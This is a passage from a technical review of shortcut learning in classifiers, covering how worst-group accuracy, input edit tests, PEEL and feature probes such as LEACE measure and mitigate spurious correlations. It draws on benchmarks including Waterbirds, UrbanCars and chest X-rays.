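All these measures count right and wrong answers, so they can't distinguish a suppressed shortcut from a decoupled one, because both produce the same answers. Reversing the correlation in the test set doesn't help, because it changes how often the shortcut misleads but not its strength in each image. A suppressed shortcut does harm only if the shortcut becomes stronger, or the core feature weaker, than in the test images.

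Such changes can occur within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the rare groups, which in Waterbirds meant changing the species they contain. A rival method called PDE had scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data, but its worst-group accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change. The drop could have happened because a suppressed shortcut took over when the birds were harder to recognise, or because the network had never learned to recognise the new species well, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

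Worst-group accuracy measures how well a network predicts with its current decision layer. It does not measure how new decision layers would behave on the same features, which *BiasFlow* (2026) treats as a separate question.

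## Changing the shortcut in the input

Group accuracy compares different images, such as land birds on land and land birds on water, whereas an edit test compares a classifier's outputs on the same image before and after an edit. The tester changes only the shortcut, for instance by replacing a lake with a forest and leaving the bird alone, and records whether the classifier's answer or score changes. If nothing else in the image has changed, the shortcut must have caused any difference. A classifier that is just bad at recognising water birds does not appear to rely on the shortcut in this test, because it is equally bad before and after the edit.

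The simplest measure is the share of answers that change. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, define the shortcut sensitivity of a classifier f as

S = Pr[f(x with the patch) ≠ f(x without the patch)]

They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then continued training with a faint 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner of every automobile image. After this further training, adding the square to 9,000 test images from the other classes changed 33.5% of the network's predictions (S = 0.335), whereas S was 0.012 before it. The network also became worse at recognising automobiles without the square, classifying only 48.3% of them correctly.

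To repair the network, Zhang and colleagues trained it further with 50 counterexamples. Half were other objects with the square, under their true labels, and half were automobiles without it. S fell by 0.234 to about 0.101, and accuracy on automobiles rose to 80.5%. In a control that used the same 50 images without the square, S fell by 0.087, so over a third of the improvement would have come from further training alone. After the repair, the square still changed about eight times as many answers as it did in the clean network. With 200 counterexamples, S was still about 0.058.

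These numbers do not measure how strongly networks usually rely on such marks. The experimenters knew what the shortcut was because they had added it, and they chose the square's brightness to give a large effect.

S counts only changed answers, so it misses a suppressed shortcut. Recording the scores would detect one, as in the example with two features. However, the scores cannot distinguish a decoupled shortcut from a deleted one, because the edit leaves them unchanged in both cases.

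### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

UrbanCars, from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, has two shortcuts, whereas Waterbirds was built around one. Each image shows a car in the middle, a background, and another object on the right. The task is to tell urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) from country cars (such as trucks and vans). In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object such as a fire hydrant beside them. Country cars mostly appear on forest or field roads, with cows or horses beside them. The background and the object are independent within each class, so both match the label in 90.25% of training images and neither does in 0.25%.

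The study calculates a gap for each kind of conflict by taking accuracy on images where the background, the object or both are misleading and subtracting accuracy on data with the training mix. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for a ResNet-50. JTT appears twice because its result depends on how long its first network trains.

| Method | Accuracy, training mix | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
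|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| GroupDRO, both labels | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |

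When GroupDRO had labels for only one shortcut, it nearly closed the gap for that shortcut but more than doubled the gap for the other. This is the Whac-A-Mole effect, in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. Cutting the groups to equal size using only the object labels widened the background gap even more, to 60.2 points.

JTT uses no group labels for training, but it has the same problem. After one pass over the data, the first network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6%. Its mistakes were therefore mostly on images with a misleading background. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%, and JTT corrected the object shortcut instead.

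In every row, the gap is smaller than under standard training for images on which both shortcuts mislead, which are also the images on which standard training does worst. Reporting only worst-group accuracy could therefore make all these methods look like improvements and hide the increase in one kind of error.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* also found a naturally occurring shortcut. Many pictures of cartons in the ImageNet training set carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. The validation pictures of cartons have none, and an ordinary ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right. The researchers built an edit test covering a thousand classes, ImageNet-W, by laying a similar transparent watermark over every validation image. The ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Larger models and models trained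 on far more data were affected less, but none was unaffected. CLIP, a model trained on image-caption pairs from the web, still gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, and one of the web collections used to train it also contains watermarked cartons.

The evidence that mitigation makes things worse is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on pictures with altered textures or backgrounds increased the gain on cartons from 30 points to 36, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three images. Training with altered backgrounds also slightly reduced the overall loss of accuracy from the watermark, from 25.4 to 25.0 points.

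The study's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate decision layer for each type of edit and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. It reduced the three gaps on UrbanCars to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Users need to know which shortcuts to edit before they can apply it.

### The additive margin rule

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a simple linear model. A core feature and several shortcuts each agree with the label some of the time, independently of one another within each class. A feature that agrees with the label with probability p has strength log(p/(1 − p)), so more reliable features are stronger. Covering a shortcut means randomising it in every training image, so that it no longer predicts the label.

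After logistic regression on unlimited data, the score in favour of the right class, called the margin, is:

M = core strength + strengths of uncovered shortcuts that point to the right label − strengths of uncovered shortcuts that mislead

The classifier is right whenever M is above zero. Covered shortcuts get a weight of zero, so they are decoupled in this report's terms. The same rule holds for noiseless data that the classifier fits with the widest possible margin, except that strength is then the square of the feature's size.

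Suppose that the core has strength 1 and that shortcuts A and B each have strength 2. This means that the core agrees with the label in 73% of the training images and each shortcut in 88%. The margins are:

| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing covered | A covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| A only | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 |
| B only | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |
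| A and B | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 |

Covering A improves the worst group's margin from −3 to −1, because A pushed the score toward the wrong class there. In the group where only B misleads, A had been offsetting B, so covering A lowers the margin from 1 to −1 and the classifier gets the whole group wrong. It now fails on two groups instead of one, and worst-group accuracy is still zero. If B is covered as well, the classifier gets every group right.

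In general, covering a shortcut makes the classifier stop classifying a group correctly if the shortcut pointed to the right label for that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's strength. In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut points to the wrong label, so covering one can only raise that group's margin.

Covering only some of the shortcuts can work, because all groups are safe once the core is stronger than the uncovered shortcuts combined. With a core of strength 3, covering A alone would have been enough.

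The rule assumes that every training image is edited. Suppose a shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.2. If only half the images are edited, it still agrees 70% of the time and has a strength of about 0.85. In simulations with half the images edited, only 35% of the predicted failures occurred, because the shortcuts that were supposed to be covered still had some influence.

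### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs, two on birds

To test whether the rule holds for deep networks, the study added four shortcuts to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images. The study trained a ResNet-18 for each of the 16 choices of which shortcuts to cover and tested each network on all 16 combinations of misleading shortcuts.

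Standard training reached 99.2% accuracy on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy averaged 0.1%, 0.7% and 6.3% with one, two and three shortcuts covered, and was 70.9% with all four covered. The rule predicts such a late jump when the core is weaker than each individual shortcut, as it was here. The worst group's average margin, which can show progress while accuracy stays near zero, improved with each additional shortcut covered.

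Where the rule predicted that covering a shortcut would hurt a group, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Of 512 comparisons, 72.5% showed a statistically significant change, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

Contrary to one prediction of the simple rule, covering another shortcut reduced accuracy by 8.5 points on average in groups where all the misleading shortcuts were already covered. Most of the loss came when the last shortcut was covered. The rule treats the core feature as equally clear in every picture of a group, but real pictures of cats and dogs vary, and the remaining shortcuts had been helping the model classify the hard ones. For the same reason, covering all the shortcuts reduced accuracy on ordinary test images from 99.2% to 73.0%. Removing a shortcut can greatly reduce accuracy when the core feature is hard to learn.

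The second experiment used photographs. *Peel, Don't Whack* rebuilt Waterbirds with an extra shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark that agreed with the label in 90% of the training images, and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. With standard training, accuracy was 91.9% on images where only the background disagreed with the label, 97.3% where only the watermark did, and 66.5% where both did. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4% but lowered accuracy where only the watermark disagreed from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8% but lowered accuracy where only the background disagreed from 91.9% to 86.2%. Covering both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

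The effect also appears on photographs, but it is several times smaller than on the cats and dogs. This may be because the pretrained network recognises most birds well enough that losing one shortcut does not change its answer.

### PEEL and the standard benchmarks

PEEL (Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn) turns the theory into a mitigation method. It starts with a network after standard training and a list of candidate edits, and then works as follows:

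1. It applies each candidate edit to held-out images and measures the average absolute change in the score.
2. It keeps the edits that move the score significantly more than harmless ones, such as mirroring the picture or slightly changing its colours.
3. It checks 50 examples of each remaining edit and drops the edit if more than 15% of its results might have altered the core.
4. It retrains the network with the surviving edits applied at random to every image, and starts again until it finds no new edit to add.

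If none of the 50 examples is bad, the true share of bad edits is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. For the watermarked birds, the list included a deliberately bad edit that replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label. This edit changed the score a lot, and only the check in step 3 excluded it. Without that check, worst-group accuracy was 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

The study compared PEEL with several other methods, including *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025), which also works without group labels but looks for shortcuts in the features instead of the picture. It takes held-out images that the network assigns to the same class, some correctly and some wrongly, and searches for a few directions in the features that are enough to produce that prediction for all of them. These directions could represent, for example, a water background shared by birds of both types.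 The method then refits the decision layer to predict the labels well from the full features but badly from those directions alone.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Spawrious is an image dataset of four dog breeds in which the location is the shortcut. In its many-to-many version, each breed appears in two locations during training and in other locations during testing.

| Method | Waterbirds with watermark | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
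|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | not run | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| GroupDRO | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| JTT | 83.1 | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| DFR | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | none available | none available | none available |
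| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

Where exact edits are available, PEEL beats every other method by using them. The result is impressive, but the comparison is unequal. The exact edits cut out the bird or car and paste it onto a new background, much as the makers of the benchmarks did, so PEEL can use any number of pictures in which the shortcut conflicts with the label. GroupDRO has only 240 such pictures on Waterbirds. The result shows how much a perfect editor helps someone who already has a list of suspected shortcuts.

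The generated edits are closer to what someone with an unfamiliar data set could do. To make them, a model captions the pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it classifies most confidently. A language model turns the differences between the two groups' captions into hypotheses, such as "a forest background", and an image generator edits the pictures accordingly.

Generated edits gave the best score in the table on many-to-many Spawrious, though only 2.4 points ahead of DFR. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, they improved on standard training but did worse than ShortcutProbe, which needs no editor. UrbanCars scores ranged from 64.8% to 76.8% across runs.

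The edits failed on CelebA. It is difficult to change a person's apparent gender without changing the hair, and in two of the three runs the checks rejected every edit, so the method returned the original network. In the third run, the method kept edits based on beards and on a sports stadium in the background, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%.

ShortcutProbe did not help on Spawrious, probably because it needs misclassified images to learn from. The held-out images came from the same locations as the training images, where the network made almost no mistakes.

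The study also ran an edit test on the finished networks, which is more informative for judging mitigation than the accuracies. It replaced the background, or the object in UrbanCars, and counted how many test predictions changed, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds, background | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 13.1 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| ShortcutProbe | 5.7 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
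| GroupDRO | 9.6 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| JTT | 12.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| DFR | 8.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

On Waterbirds, DFR and PEEL are within two points of each other in worst-group accuracy, but changing the background alters more than five times as many of DFR's answers as PEEL's. JTT raises worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points over standard training but barely reduces the number of changed answers. DFR has a higher worst-group accuracy than ShortcutProbe but is more sensitive to the background.

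PEEL has an advantage here too, since it trained on the same edits the test uses. Some answers may also change for reasons unrelated to land or water, because the replacement background can be another photograph of the same type.

### Redundant shortcuts hide from tests that count changed answers

When a picture contains several shortcuts, changing one may never change the classifier's answer because the others outweigh it. Under the additive rule, a core of strength 1 and eight shortcuts of strength 2 give an ordinary picture a margin of 17. Flipping one shortcut reduces the margin to 13, so the answer stays the same even though the classifier relies almost entirely on shortcuts.

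*Peel, Don't Whack* tested this by adding four more shortcuts to the cats and dogs, for a total of eight. After standard training, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the answers. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, so it left the network unchanged, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. It found only the corner patch in another run and all eight shortcuts in the last. The version that measured changes in the score found all eight in every run, and worst-group accuracy averaged 71.2%.

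The same pictures produced the Whac-A-Mole effect on a larger scale. Learning to ignore some shortcuts did not teach the network to ignore shortcuts in general. When the experimenter covered only the first four, average accuracy on groups where only the remaining shortcuts were misleading fell from 89.7% to 47.3%.

Scores, however, have no fixed scale. In one set of runs with the four original shortcuts, the same training procedure produced networks whose scores differed in size by a factor of about five, so a change of 4 can be large in one network and small in another. Comparing an edit's effect with the effects of harmless edits on the same network is safer than comparing raw score changes between two mitigation methods.

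### Edits that damage the object or miss the shortcut

These tests assume that the edit changes only the shortcut. That is easy to guarantee with cut-out birds and cars, but image generators can fail in two ways. If the edit damages the core, the answer may change because of that damage, and the classifier will seem more dependent on the shortcut than it is. If the edit leaves the shortcut in place, the classifier will seem less dependent than it is. For example, if swapping the background would change 10% of the answers but only half of the swaps succeed, the measured rate will be about 5%, assuming the failed swaps have no effect.

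The usual safeguard is a validator, a second model that accepts or rejects each edited picture. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, one popular editor, InstructPix2Pix, changed the bird or car in 75% to 81% of its edits. Among the edits the validator accepted, the bird or car had still changed in 38.5% on the birds with watermarks, 63.7% on Waterbirds and 81.4% on UrbanCars.

Restricting the generator to the area outside the object kept it from altering the object, but the edits often failed to change the shortcut. On Waterbirds, the validator marked 92.5% of the edits as carried out, but the background had switched type in only 53% of the accepted pictures. No editor added or removed the watermark in more than 9% of attempts, which is why the generated edits did much worse than the exact ones on the birds with watermarks.

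A validator can also share the weakness of the classifier it helps test. The study used CLIP as a validator for a network trained to generate its own edits. On the cat and dog images, that network learned to cover most of the picture with stripes and texture, and CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had altered the animal. On the bird images with watermarks, it accepted 92% of the edits that had altered the bird. CLIP itself relies on backgrounds, and without further training its worst-group accuracy on those bird images was 73.6%.

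If a known share δ of the accepted edits altered the core, and a share Γ of all accepted edits changed the answer, then the edits that left the core intact changed the answer at most Γ/(1 − δ) of the time. With Γ at 10%, this bound is 10.6% when δ is 5.8%, but 50% when δ is 80%, which is too loose to be useful. The bound does not account for edits that fail to change the shortcut.

Bad edits do more harm when they enter the training data, because they teach the network that the core does not matter. In the linear model, the share of bad edits that training can tolerate is

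δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where p is the probability that the core agrees with the label, R is the combined strength of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)). With p = 0.95, the limit is 50% if every shortcut is covered but only 7.7% if shortcuts with a combined strength of 2 remain. For noiseless data that the model fits perfectly, a single bad edit can be enough. In one simulation with 1,000 examples, it drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps.

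The same fragility appeared with photographs. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy on the birds with watermarks fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. The theory originally predicted a limit of 10% for this case. A correction for the small share of water birds, made after the result was known, lowered the limit to 3%, which fits the result.

Even a flawless edit must be compared with a suitable control edit. PEEL's version with generated hypotheses tests them on the pictures with the most extreme scores, and almost any large change will move an extreme score back towards the middle. Slightly brightening or blurring the picture is too mild a change to serve as a control. A placebo edit is better because it makes a change of the same kind and size but keeps the shortcut's value, for example by replacing a forest with another forest or by moving the watermark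 instead of removing it.

With only the mild controls, the test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos as real shortcuts. It also gave false positives in 9 of 28 checks on networks already trained with the shortcut in question randomised, which is a serious problem when checking whether mitigation has worked. Adding placebos to the controls eliminated both kinds of false positive, and the test still confirmed all 34 real edits from the first round. The placebos were chosen after the original results were known, so this fix still needs to be tested on new data.

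## Probing the features: methods and limits

Unlike group accuracy and edit tests, a probe can tell a decoupled shortcut from a deleted one, because it works on the features instead of the classifier's output. For a network trained on Waterbirds, the procedure is:

1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe cannot change the features.
2. Run images through the network and store each image's features with its background label. Held-out images are better than training images, because a network that has memorised an image may give it unusual features.
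3. Discard images at random until both backgrounds are equally common within each type of bird.
4. Train the probe on some of the remaining images.
5. Measure its accuracy on the others. Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy well above 50% means that the background is readable.

If a dataset has several pictures of the same person, they should all go on the same side of the train/test split. Otherwise, the probe could score well by recognising people. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits its chest X-rays by patient for this reason.

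The probe's score also needs a baseline, because a probe can detect some attributes before the network has learned anything about the task. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) probed the language model BERT for whether every word in the second sentence of a pair also appears in the first. The probe was right 59.7% of the time when BERT had random weights, 77.4% after general pretraining and 88.8% after standard training on MultiNLI.

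### Linear, nearest-centre and nearest-neighbour probes

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the features, as the decision layer does, so it tests for information in a form that a new decision layer could use.

A nearest-class-centre probe averages the features for each background, giving two centres μ₀ and μ₁, and assigns a new image with features h to the closer one. This amounts to checking the sign of (μ₁ − μ₀)·h − (‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²)/2, so its boundary is also linear. The probe has little capacity to memorise the training data, but it cannot adjust its weights to cancel noise.

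A nearest-neighbour probe classifies a new image by a majority vote over the labels of the stored images with the most similar features. Its decision boundary can have any shape.

The table shows three invented ways in which two features could hold a background s, which is +1 or −1 equally often:

| Features | Nearest centre | Linear | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
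| (s + n, n), where n is noise with standard deviation 3 | 63% | 100% | near 100% with enough images |
| (u, us), where u is +1 or −1 at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the second row, a linear probe can recover s exactly by subtracting one feature from the other. The nearest-centre probe uses only the first feature, because the second has the same average for both backgrounds. In the third row, the background determines whether the two features agree. Both features average zero for either background, so a linear probe trained with the usual loss outputs a probability of 50% for every image.

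Nearest-neighbour probes can miss a shortcut because they compare all 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 at once. If only a few features encode the background, the most similar images may be similar for other reasons. When one kind of probe fails to find the shortcut, that is therefore weak evidence that mitigation removed it. He et al. train both a linear probe and a small neural network, and use whichever does better on validation data.

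### Why to probe within each class

On the Waterbirds training mix, a probe for the background can reach 95% accuracy from the type of bird alone, even if mitigation has deleted the background from the features. Cutting the images to 1,241 per background would only lower this to 91.8%, because nearly all the birds on land would still be land birds and most of those on water would still be water birds. This accuracy falls to 50% only when the backgrounds are equally common within each type of bird. Balancing the training set this way would leave 480 of its 4,795 images, so the test set, which has this balance by design, is a better source of images for the probe.

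Even with a balanced set, a probe can miss background information. For example, a feature that is positive on aligned images and negative on conflicting ones is unrelated to the background over the whole set, but among water birds alone it completely determines the background. A separate probe for each class would find this relationship. Each class also needs its own score, because an average can hide a class in which the attribute is readable.

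He and colleagues calculate how well the label alone predicts the attribute. They measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random image with the attribute a higher score than a random image without it. Knowing only the label gives an AUROC of

1/2 + |β|/2

where β is the difference in how often the label occurs with and without the attribute. In their chest X-rays, the label is a collapsed lung and the attribute is a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat one. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the X-rays with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of about 0.89. If a probe exceeds this, the features must contain something more about the tube. A lower score does not show that they don't.

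Pooling the classes does not always give misleading results. Mendelson and Belinkov balanced their probing data by attribute but not within each label, and found the same trends when they split the data by label. Even within a class, a probe can still predict an attribute indirectly. For example, if patients with a larger collapse are more likely to have a tube, a probe could use the severity of the disease to predict the tube.

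### Description length and compression

A probe can reach the same accuracy on the features of two networks but need far more examples with one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, account for this difference by counting the bits needed to send the attribute labels to someone who already has the features.

With K possible values and no use of the features, each label costs log₂ K bits. This is the uniform code. In the online code, the sender transmits the first block of labels this way, and both sides then train the same probe on it. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so the total is

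L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and the sum covers all later labels. Mendelson and Belinkov divide the uniform code length by the online code length and call the result compression. A compression of 1 means that the features did not help.

Here are invented figures for 1,000 images with two equally common backgrounds:

| Images | Uniform code | Network A | Network B |
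|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101–200 | 100 bits | 50 bits | 90 bits |
| 201–400 | 200 bits | 50 bits | 120 bits |
| 401–1,000 | 600 bits | 60 bits | 60 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 260 bits | 370 bits |
| Compression | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 |

In the last block, each label takes 0.1 bits to encode on both networks, which means the probe gives the correct background a probability of about 0.93. A probe trained on all the data would probably be about equally accurate on both networks, but the background is easier to extract from A, where the probe predicts it well after far fewer examples.

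Compression, like accuracy, should be measured on balanced data. If 95% of the images had the same background, a code that used only that frequency, and none of the features, would need 0.29 bits per label and reach a compression of 3.5.

### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the features of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

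A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points, with real-task accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, the usual way to regularize such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

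Comparing features by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The same could happen when comparing a network before and after mitigation.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a network's features cannot contain the answers to a random task. Its probing method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method tested, but the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. In Hewitt and Liang's control-task design, the random tag depends on the word, which the features encode. A high control score may therefore partly reflect how easily the probe can identify words.

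Pictures have no equivalent of distinct words, but a tester can shuffle the attribute labels within each class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models, shuffling the real labels among internal states at the same position in the text. On Waterbirds, the tester would shuffle the background labels among the water birds and, separately, among the land birds. The control probe could then use how common each background is in each class, but not what the individual pictures show.

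### Probes that use the core feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use the core features even when it could predict the attribute without them. Their proof assumes that a separate set of features predicts the attribute perfectly. A probe that maximises its margin, the distance between its boundary and the nearest examples, will still give the core features some weight if they agree with the attribute on those examples.

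For example, let the first of two features represent the background and the second the bird:

| | Features |
|---|---|
| Water bird on water | (1, 1) |
| Land bird on land | (−1, −1) |
| Land bird on water | (3, −1) |
| Water bird on land | (−3, 1) |

The first feature alone identifies the background every time, with a margin of 1. The sum of the two features also identifies it every time, but with a margin of 1.41, so the widest-margin probe gives the bird as much weight as the background.

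This matters most for methods that use a probe to remove a shortcut. Iterative null-space projection removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe and repeats. In the example, the first step removes the sum of the features, which moves every aligned image to (0, 0). Even a decision layer that had relied only on the bird, and not the shortcut, could no longer classify any aligned image.

Kumar and colleagues checked this on text classifiers that could not have learned the shortcut, because all their training examples had the same attribute value. Whenever the label and the attribute were correlated in the data used for removal, projection eventually reduced the MultiNLI classifier's accuracy to chance. Accuracy on two collections of tweets fell below 60%. Stopping the projection early could still leave a classifier more reliant on the shortcut than before. In a synthetic task where label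 and attribute agreed 80% of the time, changing the shortcut in the input moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25% by the time its accuracy began to drop.

Adversarial training had a related problem on MultiNLI. It reduced the probe's accuracy to roughly the rate at which label and attribute agree, which is the accuracy expected if the shortcut were gone and the core feature remained, but the classifier still relied on negation words. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing every removal method on a classifier that does not use the shortcut, to check that the method does not introduce it. They get a cleaner probe by training it on examples that all share one label, the same remedy as probing within each class.

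### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) shows that no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the average feature vector is the same for every value of the attribute. The usual losses are convex, so a linear probe's average loss on the images with one background is at least its loss on their average feature vector. If that average is the same for every background, a probe that ignores the features can do at least as well.

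The method of the same name enforces this condition with a formula instead of training a probe:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P keeps only the directions that vary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original features removes those directions. Of all affine maps that meet the condition, this one changes the features least in mean squared distance.

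The guarantee covers less than it seems to. Take the earlier classifier with a core feature c and a shortcut s, and suppose that the backgrounds are equally common and 95% of the images are aligned. LEACE leaves a single number proportional to c − 0.9s:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Land bird | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| Water bird | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The average, weighted by how often each combination occurs, is zero for both backgrounds, so a linear probe trained on all the images outputs 50% every time. Within either type of bird, however, a simple threshold identifies the background perfectly. Because the sign indicates the type of bird, a threshold at zero would also get the background right on 95% of all images. The theorem limits a linear probe's loss but not the accuracy of every possible threshold.

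He et al. prove that this conflict is general. If label and attribute are correlated and the features still predict the label linearly, the averages cannot be equal both overall and within each class. After applying LEACE to 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, they could still detect the attribute within classes on all four image models they tested. On the chest X-rays, a probe given only the features left after erasure predicted the chest tube less well than the diagnosis alone did. This would have passed as successful erasure, but the chest tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their own variant equalises the averages within each class. In the example, it would leave c and remove s.

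Information left within classes may also explain a result in *LEACE*. After the method erased gender from BERT's features for short biographies, the gap between men and women in how often a classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to these features, the gap rose to 0.158.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear information. In the third row of the table of probes, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing and a nearest-neighbour probe would still predict the background perfectly. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the features, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. The condition also holds exactly only on the data used to compute the formula.

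### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Even a perfect probe would show only that an attribute can be read from the features, not that the classifier uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites work on synthetic brain scans in which networks encoded biases that they did not use for the main task.

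In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tried to connect the two by changing how easily an attribute could be read from the features. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays, and added a second output that predicted the patient's age. Strengthening the training signal from the age output made the features encode age more strongly, and reversing it made them encode age less. They trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 settings.

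They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict age. Without the second output, the probe's average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the mean age and 6.4 for a network trained to predict age. They also measured each network's unfairness by how much its true and false positive rates changed with age. If age acts as a shortcut, networks with a larger probe error should be fairer, so error and unfairness should be negatively correlated.

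To check the test, Brown and colleagues discarded some of the X-rays to create one training set with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and another with almost none. They also applied it to a skin-condition classifier:

| Task and data | Age difference between classes | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, larger difference | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
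| Effusion, balanced | near zero | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The three effusion results are in the expected order. They also show that probe error is a poor measure of how much a network uses age. Among networks in which age was equally readable, with probe errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, those trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on data with the larger age difference.

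The acne result is best read as inconclusive. Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not seem to cause the classifier's unequal performance by age. But the acne correlation is close to the one they count as shortcut learning in the original effusion data, although the two fall on opposite sides of the usual significance threshold.

The same test found a shortcut based on race in a classifier for enlarged hearts. The test requires a method that can vary the attribute's readability over a wide range, and it detects a relationship but does not measure how much harm the shortcut does. Reversing the training signal may damage other features, so a correlation across the 125 networks does not perfectly isolate the effect of age. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly, counting only effects of the attribute that reduce fairness without considerably improving performance.

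### Measuring the angle between task and shortcut

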